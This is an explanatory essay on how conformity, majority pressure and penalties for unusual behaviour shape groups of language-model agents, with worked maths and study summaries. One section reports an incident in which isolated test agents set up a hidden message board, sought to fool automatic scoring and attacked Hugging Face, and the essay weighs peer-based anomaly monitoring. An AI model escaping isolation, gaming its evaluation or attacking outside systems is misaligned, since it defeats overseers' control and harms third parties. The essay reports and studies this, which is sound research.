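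Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four before choosing reduced average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75. An agent can't recommend a song it hasn't read, so a short reading list gives popular songs a second advantage. Making the models' output less random did not help.

Songs have no correct answer, so a "wrong" outcome here is only one that differs from what the same model would choose without seeing counts. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, and a mixed population might herd less. The comparison with people is rough, since people heard real music, downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and sampled as many as they liked. Most importantly, the agents were not rewarded for agreeing or punished for standing out. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less easily influenced on simple tasks like this one, but suggest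 that social pressure and incentives could make cascades more likely.

### When can a majority trap a group?

The song experiment shows that populations drift, but not which ones will get stuck. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) used the physics of magnets to derive a condition for getting stuck. They gave each of 50 copies of a model one of two opinions, for example "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". They repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it the opinions of all the others and asked which one it supported. The copy had no memory and did not see its own earlier opinion. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

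Write *N*ₐ and *N*ᵦ for the numbers of agents that hold the first and second opinion, and *N* for the total. The state of the group is

*m* = (*N*ₐ − *N*ᵦ)/*N*

which runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. De Marzo and colleagues found that, for almost all models and opinion pairs, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion follows one rule:

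*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, β is the pull of the majority, and *h* is the agent's own bias towards the first opinion. An agent with *h* = 0.3 is undecided when *m* is −0.3, that is, when 65% of the group holds the second opinion.

Suppose two populations have this bias of 0.3, one with β = 1.5 and the other with β = 3. In both, 90% of agents currently hold the second opinion, so *m* is −0.8. With β = 1.5, an agent picks the first opinion 18% of the time. That is more than the 10% who hold it now, so support for it grows and the group recovers. With β = 3, an agent picks the first opinion only 5% of the time, so support for it shrinks further.

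A group is in a steady state when the agents' choices reproduce the current split:

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]

If *h* is positive, a steady state with a negative *m* is a trap, because most agents hold the opinion they would otherwise disfavour. To find where the trap disappears, plot both sides of the equation against *m*. The left side is a straight line with a slope of 1 and the right side is an S-curve. As *h* increases, the curve shifts until it only just touches the line at the trap, and there its slope must also be 1:

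β(1 − tanh²[β(*m* + *h*)]) = 1

In a steady state the tanh equals *m*, so this becomes 1 − *m*² = 1/β, and the trap vanishes at *m* = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this back into the steady-state equation gives the largest bias at which a trap can exist:

*h*꜀ = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The formula applies when β is above 1. With a weaker pull there is no trap at all.

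| With a bias of 0.3 | β = 1.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical bias *h*꜀ | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Result from an even split | About 98% hold the favoured opinion | Almost all hold the favoured opinion |
| Result when 90% start with the disfavoured opinion | About 98% hold the favoured opinion | About 98% hold the disfavoured opinion |

The bias keeps the first population from settling on the wrong answer, but not the second. An operator who tested both from an even split would see no problem with either, because the second population settles on the wrong answer only when about 74% or more of its agents start there.

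More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the trap region for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the boundary by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 random opinion pairs for each model. Groups inside the boundary mostly stayed on the disfavoured side, and groups outside it returned to the favoured opinion.

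De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state "misaligned" only in the sense that it goes against the model's own leaning. Many of the pairs concern politics or taste and have no correct answer, and a model's leaning could itself be bad. The region's exact boundary also depends on the prompt's wording. When they rephrased the introduction to the prompt, the S-shape remained but β and *h* shifted, which could move some pairs into or out of the region.

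The two studies appear to disagree about whether better models conform more. Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herded less, while De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow the majority more, though the effect was pronounced in only one of three model families. Differences between the experiments might explain this. De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to a minimum, and their agents saw only a list of names and opinions. A better model may follow the majority more in that setting because it reads the list more accurately and has no other information, whereas in the song experiment it could weigh the counts against the lyrics.

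### Why does the group stay wrong after the cause has gone?

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which always support one opinion, and later removed them. In one test with Gemma 3 27B, the agents chose whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex. The 50 ordinary agents leaned towards self-identification, but 35 stubborn agents moved them to the other opinion, and the ordinary agents kept it after the stubborn ones had gone. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

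The agents in these groups have no memory. Each responds to the majority it sees at that moment, and once the stubborn agents have gone, that majority consists of the agents they converted, which keep one another converted. Physicists call this dependence on past states hysteresis, and it also explains why a piece of iron stays magnetised after the magnet is taken away.

The equations also show how many stubborn agents it takes to move a group. In the example with β = 3 and a bias of 0.3, about 36 stubborn agents can push 50 ordinary ones into the trap. Five stubborn agents who support the favoured opinion are enough to get them out, because the ordinary agents already lean that way. Without any bias, it would take about 16 in either direction.

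I calculated this from the theory, and small groups will depart from it by chance. But it suggests that a few persistent dissenters can be very valuable when they hold the view the others would reach independently. They would also be the most obvious outliers, so an operator that removed statistical outliers would probably remove them first.

### Do larger groups or different connections help?

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that increasing a population's size removes the effects of chance but not of bias, so a larger population does not necessarily average out its mistakes. They studied a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters and has no information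 about the wider group.

With GPT-4o and one pair of words, groups of three settled on the more successful word 60% of the time, groups of 10 did so 72% of the time, groups of 100 98% of the time, and groups of 1,000 practically always. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. To study groups this large, Flint and colleagues recorded each model's probabilities for every possible memory and used them to simulate the agents. The simulations closely matched direct tests with the models.

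Groups did not always settle on the word that their members individually preferred. Sometimes a group amplified a preference its members already had, and sometimes it developed one when they had none. All four models started out nearly neutral between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". Some groups reversed their members' preference. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

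A small pilot can therefore be misleading. An operator who tests three agents might see varied outcomes and conclude that the system has no strong tendency, even though a thousand copies would make the same choice every time. The study's senior author, quoted in a university summary by Quadir, advises developers to test a range of group sizes.

The song experiment had 720 agents in each influence world, and its outcomes were still unpredictable, probably because all the agents saw the same running count, so an early accident influenced everyone who came later. In the naming game, each agent sees only its own recent partners, and in a large group the accidents in different places cancel out. Predictability may therefore depend as much on what agents can see of one another as on how many there are.

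Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied these connections. Seven agents judged whether 448 claims from a fact-checking website were true, and each saw the judgements and confidence of between two and six neighbours. With more neighbours, they agreed sooner and were usually more accurate. Groups of GPT-3.5 agents that gave their neighbours' judgements a lot of weight were right 70% of the time with two neighbours and 75% with six, compared with 64% for the model alone. But better-connected groups were more likely to become confident in a wrong answer when the early judgements were wrong.

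The conformity in this study was partly built in. After each round, a formula replaced each agent's answer with a weighted combination of its own judgement and its neighbours', using a weight that Han and colleagues had chosen. In most tests, results were best when the formula gave substantial weight to an agent's own judgement and some to its neighbours'. The models were also old, chosen so that they could not have seen the claims in training.

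Han and colleagues also tried groups in which a central agent made the final decision after reading reports from two branches, one using the same model as the central agent and the other using a different one. The central agent agreed more often with the branch that used its own model, even when the other branch was more accurate. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning. A simpler explanation could be that copies of one model tend to make the same judgements, whether or not they favour each other. Either way, a minority that uses a better model may have little influence when the majority's model makes the final decision.

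### What might a penalty add?

None of these studies tested whether punishing minority positions makes a wrong consensus more likely or more durable. Flint and colleagues deducted points for a mismatch but never varied the deduction, so their results don't show what effect it had. The link to sanctions is therefore an inference, though the rule from De Marzo and colleagues makes that inference fairly precise.

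The rule implies that the odds of an agent picking the first opinion are e^(2β(*m* + *h*)). Suppose that a penalty multiplies these odds by e^(2*km*), so that it weighs more heavily the more an agent is outnumbered. The agent then behaves as if it had

β′ = β + *k* and *h*′ = β*h*/(β + *k*)

The penalty strengthens the pull of the majority and weakens the agent's own bias. Without the penalty, the population with β = 1.5 and a bias of 0.3 was safe. With *k* = 0.4, its β rises to 1.9 and its bias falls to 0.237, just below the new critical value of 0.244, so it can now get trapped on the wrong opinion. A penalty of this size roughly halves the odds that an agent picks the first opinion when 90% of the others hold the second.

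Most anomaly detectors use a threshold, so an operator might penalise only opinions held by fewer than 10% of agents. This penalty would not affect an evenly divided group or create a wrong majority, but it could keep one in place. If it cut the odds of picking the rare opinion to a third, a large population with β = 1.5 and a bias of 0.3 could remain stuck with about 95% of its agents on the disfavoured side. The same penalty would help protect a good consensus from a few attackers.

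A penalty could also keep an information cascade going. After its more thorough test, the tenth agent in the earlier example thinks A has a 62% chance of working and B a 38% chance. Choosing A raises its chance of being right by about 25 percentage points. If the penalty for standing out is more than a quarter of the value of a right answer, the agent does better to choose B, and the later agents never learn that anyone had evidence against B.

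These calculations assume that agents take the penalty into account, which they may not. If most conformity comes from treating other agents' answers as evidence, as Hu and Qu's results suggest, a penalty might change β very little. A researcher could test this without running a whole group, by showing one agent the same lists of opinions with and without a stated penalty for unusual answers and fitting β and *h* in each case. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) gives some reason to think this would work. It reports that measurements of one agent were enough to predict how far posts would spread through a network of agents, provided that the agent saw the same social information in both settings. If the change in fitted values would move a population across the boundary, the researcher could then run the whole group, starting with most agents on the disfavoured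 side, and see whether it recovered.

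## What is lost, and what is gained, when unusual actions are suppressed?

Penalising unusual behaviour does damage only if some of that behaviour is useful. An agent may act unusually because it has found a better method, has the right answer when its peers are wrong, serves unusual users, or refuses to join in something harmful. It may also have malfunctioned, or an attacker may have taken it over. A penalty based on unusualness alone applies equally to all these cases, so its value depends on how common each case is and how much it matters.

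### Trying new methods

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents a fishing game in which a group can fail by catching too little as well as too much. Each round, agents who share a lake choose how hard to fish, eat a fixed amount and may give up some of their own resources to punish one another. They also see how some of the others are doing and vote on a norm for the group. Nobody tells them how fishing affects the stock, so they have to work out a sustainable catch from experience.

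If *R* is the stock left after fishing and *K* is the most the lake can hold, then before the next round the stock grows by

*rR*(1 − *R*/*K*)

This growth is largest when the lake is half full, where it equals *rK*/4. On the harsh lake *r* is 0.2, so the group can take 5% of the lake's capacity every round without depleting it. On the rich lake *r* is 0.6, so the group can take 15%. A group that kept to the harsh lake's limit on the rich lake would give up two-thirds of the available catch, and would learn this only if somebody exceeded the limit. In the version with rule-based agents, the others punish anyone who does so.

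Among these simple rule-following programs, groups that mixed cautious and greedy agents survived longest on the rich lake. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to variety giving these groups more strategies to select from. On the harsh lake, where an overfished stock recovers slowly, all-cautious groups did best.

Mixed groups of language models had no consistent advantage on the rich lake, but the model that experimented most did well. Groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the 50-round limit. They adjusted their target early on and cautiously raised it after round 40. Groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agents soon settled on conservative norms and typically lasted about 30 rounds. Experimentation is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the study did not isolate its effect. The models differ in many other ways, and each condition had only ten runs.

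### Holding a correct minority answer

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which ten agents check a viral news story. Seven search quickly and find the story on well-known sites, while three investigate further and trace it to a retracted paper. A final agent weighs their reports and concludes that the story is true. In the paper's experiments, the majority view also tended to prevail, even when the moderating agent initially disagreed with it.

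In another of their tests, a "senior clinician" agent recommended a treatment plan that differed from the medical guidelines, and the rest of the team followed it in all ten runs. Here the dissenting agent had the weaker case, and the others followed it because of its title.

A minority answer is valuable only if it can change minds. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured how often correct and incorrect peers change a model's answer. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. The peers were all correct, all gave the same wrong answer, or were mixed.

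| Model | Correct answers lost, mixed peers | Correct answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers fixed, mixed peers | Wrong answers fixed, all peers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 96% | 56% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 80% | 44% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 61% | 24% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| All four | 16% | 63% | 33% | 52% |

Models gave up correct answers 47 percentage points more often when their peers were unanimously wrong than when the peers were mixed, but fixed wrong answers only 19 points more often when the peers were unanimously right. Qu and colleagues conclude that these models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They add that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons, which might have helped it.

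Part of the gap also comes from the choice of baseline. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer was already ahead. Making all six peers correct added only three votes for that answer, while making all six wrong removed its three votes and raised one wrong answer from at most one vote to six. If we compare only the unanimous conditions, the rates are 63% and 52%, a much smaller difference.

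Those two rates show when following unanimous peers is worthwhile. Take a model that is right 70% of the time by itself, and suppose its peers are right a share *c* of the time, independently of the model. Seeing their answers helps if

0.52 × 0.3 × *c* > 0.63 × 0.7 × (1 − *c*)

which requires *c* to be above about 74%. The peers therefore have to be somewhat more accurate than the model itself.

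The table also suggests that silencing a correct minority would lead other agents to abandon more of their correct answers. The models kept 84% of their correct answers when they saw three correct peers, but 37% when they saw none. A single correct peer would probably protect them less, since Soffer and colleagues found that one helped little. Prompting the models to reconsider was no substitute for correct peers, because it made them less likely to change any answer, right or wrong.

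### Serving unusual users or data

An agent can look unusual just because its users are unusual. Researchers have studied a similar problem in federated learning, where many devices or organisations train one model together without pooling their data. Each participant uses its own data to compute an update to the model and sends only that update to a server, which averages the updates. A malicious participant could ruin the average with one enormous update, so many servers use robust aggregation, which limits the influence of updates that are far from the rest, for example by taking the median instead.

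Suppose 12 clinics train a model in this way. Eight treat mainly younger patients and send 0 because their data show no need to change one of the model's settings. Four treat mainly older patients and send 3. The average is 1 but the median is 0, so the four clinics with older patients have no influence on the result, even though all 12 clinics are honest.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) that several standard robust methods can perform badly on varied data even when no participant is malicious. They propose shuffling the updates into small groups, averaging each group and applying the robust method to those averages. If the server pairs the 12 clinics at random and takes the median of the six averages, the result depends on the shuffle but is about 1.1 on average, close to the true figure. But a malicious clinic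 now spoils its partner's update as well.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023), by Allouah and colleagues, avoids the random shuffle. It replaces each update with the average of the updates nearest to it, itself included. To withstand two malicious clinics out of 12, the server averages the nearest ten. The updates from clinics with younger patients then become 0.6 and the others become 1.2, so the median is 0.6. The older patients' data now has some influence, though less than in a plain average.

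Neither method has to decide which outliers are honest, but neither can remove the conflict entirely, because the more the honest participants differ, the easier it is for a malicious one to pass as an unusual honest one. An operator that compares agents serving different customers would face the same difficulty. For example, an agent whose users write in a rare language may need tools that its peers never use.

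### Refusing to join in

In the cases so far, the majority was mistaken or merely different, but in July 2026 it was misbehaving. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the records with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

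Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they used the board to look for ways to fool the test's automatic scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and tended to help their peers.

Most of the 500 or so agents that never took part in the attack had probably stopped running or were no longer using the board, rather than refusing to join. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly, so at most about 53 stayed out. At least one agent did refuse, after concluding that another agent's actions were malicious.

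Nobody was policing these agents by comparing them with their peers. If somebody had been, the result would have depended on which agents counted as peers.

| Agents in the comparison | Share that joined the attack | Which agents look unusual |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched, assuming 20,000 | 3.5% | Those that joined |
| The 1,200 or so that used the board | About 58% | Neither side clearly |
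| The 533 active before the attack | Over 90% | Those that stayed out |

In a comparison with every agent, the attackers would have been a small minority, and a penalty for unusual behaviour would have fallen on them, which would have helped the operator. But a detector that compared only agents in contact with each other would have treated the attack as normal and flagged the refusals.

On July 11, the share of active board users taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. A baseline that updated every few hours would have marked the attackers as unusual in the early morning, but the abstainers by the afternoon.

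These figures are approximate because METR's investigators had six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they expect some errors remain. The attack shows that peers can be a poor standard when most of them are doing something harmful. It doesn't show how a penalty would have affected the agents' choices, since no agent faced one for staying out.

### The case for suppression

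Most unusual actions may well be mistakes. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When four agree and one dissents, the dissenter is right only 1.5% of the time, because that requires all four of the others to be wrong. An operator who overruled every lone dissenter would rarely lose a correct answer.

Shared errors weaken this argument but don't defeat it. Suppose four of the five agents use one method, which fails for all of them on the same 5% of questions, and the fifth uses a different method that answers 80% of those questions correctly. A lone dissenter is then right about 11% of the time, which is enough to make dissent worth checking, although it is still usually wrong.

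Predictable agents are also easier to oversee. The agents studied in the Hugging Face investigation had invented their own abbreviations, mailboxes and rules for who could give orders, and their messages were hard to interpret without a lot of context. METR estimates that its investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Much of that cost was due to the amount of data, but agents that kept to known procedures would have been easier to follow.

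Unusual activity can also be a useful warning. On July 4, before the attack, agents used an internal OpenAI system so heavily that it failed. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests and replaced the system, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there. The benefit was short-lived because agents set up new message boards within days, but a monitor that ignored unusual activity would have missed the warning.

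A common rule can also help a group. Gupta and colleagues tested three language models in versions of their fishing game with parts removed. Groups that could neither vote on a norm nor learn from their peers' results lasted about 16 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from peers lasted about 18, and groups that could only vote lasted about 27. The shared norm seems to have helped much more than imitation did. This supports giving agents clear common rules more than it supports making them copy one another.

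### When punishment sustains cooperation

The best-known evidence in favour of punishment comes from experiments with people, especially those that Fehr and Gächter published in 2002. These experiments used a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. In a typical version, four players get 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. Each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group as a whole, but the contributor loses 0.6. A player who keeps all 20 tokens ends up with 12 more than if they had contributed them.

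After seeing what everyone contributed, players can pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. If the other three spend a total of 4 tokens, they cancel the 12 tokens that a free rider gains by not contributing. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) estimates that, among people, having punishment available raises each player's contribution in the final round by about 12 tokens.

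In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the further a player's contribution fell below the group average, the more heavily the others punished that player. This resembles an anomaly score, except that here the distance from the average reflects harm to the group. Players mostly did not punish those who were unusual for giving more than average.

Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can sustain harmful or pointless behaviour just as well. The title of their paper says that it allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)". A simplified version of the argument starts with *n* agents that follow some custom, which costs each of them *c*. An agent that drops the custom saves *c*, but each of the others then fines it *p*. It does better to comply if

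(*n* − 1)*p* > *c*

This condition does not depend on whether the custom benefits anyone. Eight agents that fine each other 3 units could keep up a useless custom that costs each of them 20, because the other seven would fine any agent that dropped it a total of 21.

Punishing others uses up an agent's resources, so agents might follow the custom but leave the punishing to somebody else. Boyd and Richerson's "moralists" prevent this by punishing anyone who fails to punish. Once everyone complies, there is hardly anyone to punish, so maintaining the threat takes few resources. If agents enforced a norm on each other this way, they could make group members keep to an overcautious fishing limit or join an attack.

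### What happens when language models punish each other?

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) tested Boyd and Richerson's strategies with eight copies of Llama 3 70B. The agents meet for meals and split the bill. Each can order a budget meal, which keeps everyone's costs down, or a premium one that the others help to pay for. Each agent's prompt gives it one of four starting strategies.

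| Strategy | What it orders | Whom it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant cooperator | Premium until punished, then budget | Nobody |
| Easy-going cooperator | Budget | Nobody |
| Cooperator-punisher | Budget | Agents that order premium |
| Moralist | Budget | Agents that order premium, and agents that fail to punish |

After each meal, an agent compares its total payoff with a random agent's and may switch to that agent's strategy. When the experimenters set the fine at three or six times the cost of imposing it, the reluctant cooperators died out. When they let the model set the amounts, the reluctant cooperators took over, by the second round in one set-up.

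Moralists punish easy-going cooperators, which always order the budget meal, only because they don't help to enforce the group's norm. The rule therefore penalises agents that never harmed the group. Cooperator-punishers also always order the budget meal, but moralists punish any that fail to punish a non-punisher.

The experiment consisted of six runs of ten rounds each, and the prompts and a formula determined much of the outcome. The models followed their assigned strategies perfectly. An agent switched strategies with probability

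1 / (1 + e^(−*g*))

where *g* is the other agent's payoff minus its own. If the other agent was 3 units ahead, the chance of switching was about 95%. This formula, and not the model's own judgement, spread the successful strategies. The results therefore show that language models can act out Boyd and Richerson's theory, but they say little about how a model would respond to a fine if nobody had told it what to do.

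Teo left that choice to the models. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of the public goods game, with and without punishment. The experiment covered six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model.

| Model size, in billions of parameters | Change in final contribution when punishment was available | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.3 tokens | Little difference |
| 1.5 | −2.2 | Those who gave more |
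| 3 | −2.3 | Little difference |
| 7 | −2.0 | Those who gave more |
| 14 | −2.2 | Those who gave more |
| 32 | −0.5 | Those who gave less |

Punishment slightly reduced contributions at every model size, whereas it raised human players' contributions by about 12 tokens. At three of the six sizes, the most generous agents received more punishment than the others. Some human groups also punish generous players, often in revenge for earlier punishment. Revenge doesn't explain the models' behaviour, because being punished in one round was almost uncorrelated with punishing others in the next. Teo suggests that the models punished whichever contributor stood out most. At two of the three sizes, the most generous agents already received more punishment in the first round, but with the 7-billion-parameter model they received less at first.

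If Teo is right, agents can punish an honest, generous peer for standing out. The evidence is still limited. The study is a working draft that covers one family of older, fairly small models, and the pattern changed with the wording of the instructions. The software also counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish.

A third study, by Gupta and colleagues, offers evidence about punishment only from its rule-based simulation. When they switched punishment off in round 15, cooperation collapsed and the stock of fish ran down faster. When they removed parts of the game for language models, they varied voting and learning from peers but not punishment, so those results don't show whether punishment helped.

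These experiments suggest that punishment can support cooperation among artificial agents when someone has specified who should be punished. They give little reason to trust language models to choose the targets themselves, at least among the models tested.

### How large must the rare loss be?

Even if most unusual actions are worthless, suppressing them can cost more than it saves. Take 100 unusual actions and compare each with what the usual action would have achieved. Suppose 90 make no difference, 9 gain 5 units each, and 1 causes a loss of *L*. Suppressing all of them gives up 9 × 5 = 45 units and avoids the loss, so it pays only if *L* is more than 45. In general, if a share *u* of unusual actions is useful, with an average gain of *g*, and a share *q* is harmful, suppression pays when

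*qL* > *ug*

The figures are invented, and the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Suppression pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Harmful actions are ten times rarer | 450 |
| Suppression stops only half of the harm | 90 |
| Other agents copy each useful discovery, so it gains ten times as much | 450 |
| Unusual actions also prevent a loss of this size, half as often as they cause one | 90 |
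| They prevent such a loss as often as they cause one | No amount |

A trip planner that tries a new tool might waste a few minutes or produce a bad itinerary, which the user can reject. Suppressing its unusual actions is hard to justify because the worst outcome is minor and correctable. If an agent can transfer a company's money or delete its backups, one bad action could do thousands of times more harm than a better method would do good. Suppressing unusual transfers and deletions could then be worthwhile even if almost all of them were harmless. The operator could still let the same agent experiment with how it searches or writes.

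Averages also understate a loss that would end the operation, because no later gains could make up for it. If each unusual action has an independent 1% chance of causing such a loss, the chance that it happens within 100 actions is 63%. An operator might reasonably refuse that risk even if the average result looked good.

Rare losses are hard to measure. After 300 harmless unusual actions, an operator can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 1%. The true rate could be one in 200 or one in a million, and in the second case a harmful action would have to do 5,000 times as much damage to justify suppressing unusual actions. Someone who fears a catastrophe can therefore justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough loss, and past records will seldom show whether the restriction is warranted.

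Checking unusual actions before they take effect is often better than allowing or suppressing them all. Suppose a check lowers the payoff by 0.1 units, stops 90% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 10% of useful ones.

| Policy for the 100 actions | Net result | Best policy if the loss is |
|---|---|---|
| Allow them all | 45 − *L* | Below about 16 |
| Check each one | 30.5 − 0.1*L* | Between about 16 and 305 |
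| Suppress them all | 0 | Above 305 |

Losses must now be nearly seven times as large as before for full suppression to be the best choice. Checking would be the best choice over a narrower range of losses if checks were slow or unreliable, as they might be for actions that no reviewer has seen before.

Some unusual actions prevent disasters, so a very large possible loss does not always favour suppression. An agent that refuses to take part in an attack, or reports a fault that its peers have missed, may prevent as much harm as a malicious agent could cause. If such actions are as common as harmful ones, a larger *L* increases the harm from suppression as fast as the benefit. On the message board on July 11, the agents that stayed out of the attack had become the unusual ones, so a penalty for differing from peers there would have discouraged refusal and done nothing to stop the attack.

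## Does the resulting sameness make agents fail together?

A group of agents can become more dangerous, even if its average failure rate stays the same, when its members start to fail on the same tasks. Their failures are correlated if they coincide more often than independent errors would. Suppose 100 agents each fail on 5% of tasks. If their failures are independent, about five agents fail on a typical task, and the other 95 can notice the problem or do the work instead. If all 100 always fail together, the average is still five failures per task, but on one task in 20 every agent fails.

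The pairwise correlation ρ measures how closely two agents' failures go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For *n* agents that each fail at rate *p*, the variance of the share that fails is

*p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this formula by adding up each agent's contributions to the variance. Each of the *n* agents contributes its own variance, *p*(1 − *p*), plus ρ*p*(1 − *p*) for each of the *n* − 1 other agents. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the formula. A group of *n* agents with correlation ρ therefore varies as much as a group of *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent agents.

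| Correlation | Standard deviation of the share that fails | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 3.1% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 12.1% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 21.8% | 1 |

The table is for 100 agents with a 5% failure rate. Even a correlation of 0.01, which most tests would miss, halves the equivalent number. Adding agents doesn't help much, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, a million agents are equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones.

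The simplest way to get a correlation of 0.3 is for all the agents to succeed or fail together on 30% of tasks and independently on the rest. All 100 then fail together on 1.5% of tasks. If they were fully independent, even 20 of them would fail the same task only about once in ten million tasks.

Correlation between agents' failures matters when agents vote, check each other's work or serve as backups, or when many failures at once do more damage than the same number spread out. If each failure does the same damage whatever the other agents do, the expected damage depends only on the average failure rate.

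### Can a more accurate shared method make things worse?

People often compare algorithmic monoculture to a field planted with a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm without any such shock. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm. The firms' own rankings are independent, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

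In this example, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the rankings contain one of the kinds of random error that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| This firm uses | The other firm uses its own ranking | The other firm uses the algorithm |
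|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 6.18 each, less than the 6.21 they would have had without it.

The loss arises because the firm that chooses second gets the runner-up on a list whose mistakes already affected the first choice. An independent ranking would give it a separate estimate of who is best. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this loss can happen whenever two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm must also be better off when the competitor choosing before it is less accurate.

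In this example the loss is under half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better. Both firms would gain from sharing one that put the best candidate first 64% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

The firms in this model are free to use different methods but choose the shared one. A penalty for being an outlier would give them another reason to choose it, and a large enough penalty could keep them using it even if their own rankings became more accurate.

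### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, averaged across pairs, where random choices would match 13% of the time. On the second, the average was 60%, where random choices would match 33%.

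Models from the same company matched more often, by 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also matched more often, by about 5 points on the first leaderboard and 13 on the second. Some of the effect of accuracy could come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both give the true answer to a wrongly marked question count as sharing an error.

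Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel that votes. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The comparable figure for people was 5.8.

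All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculated that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

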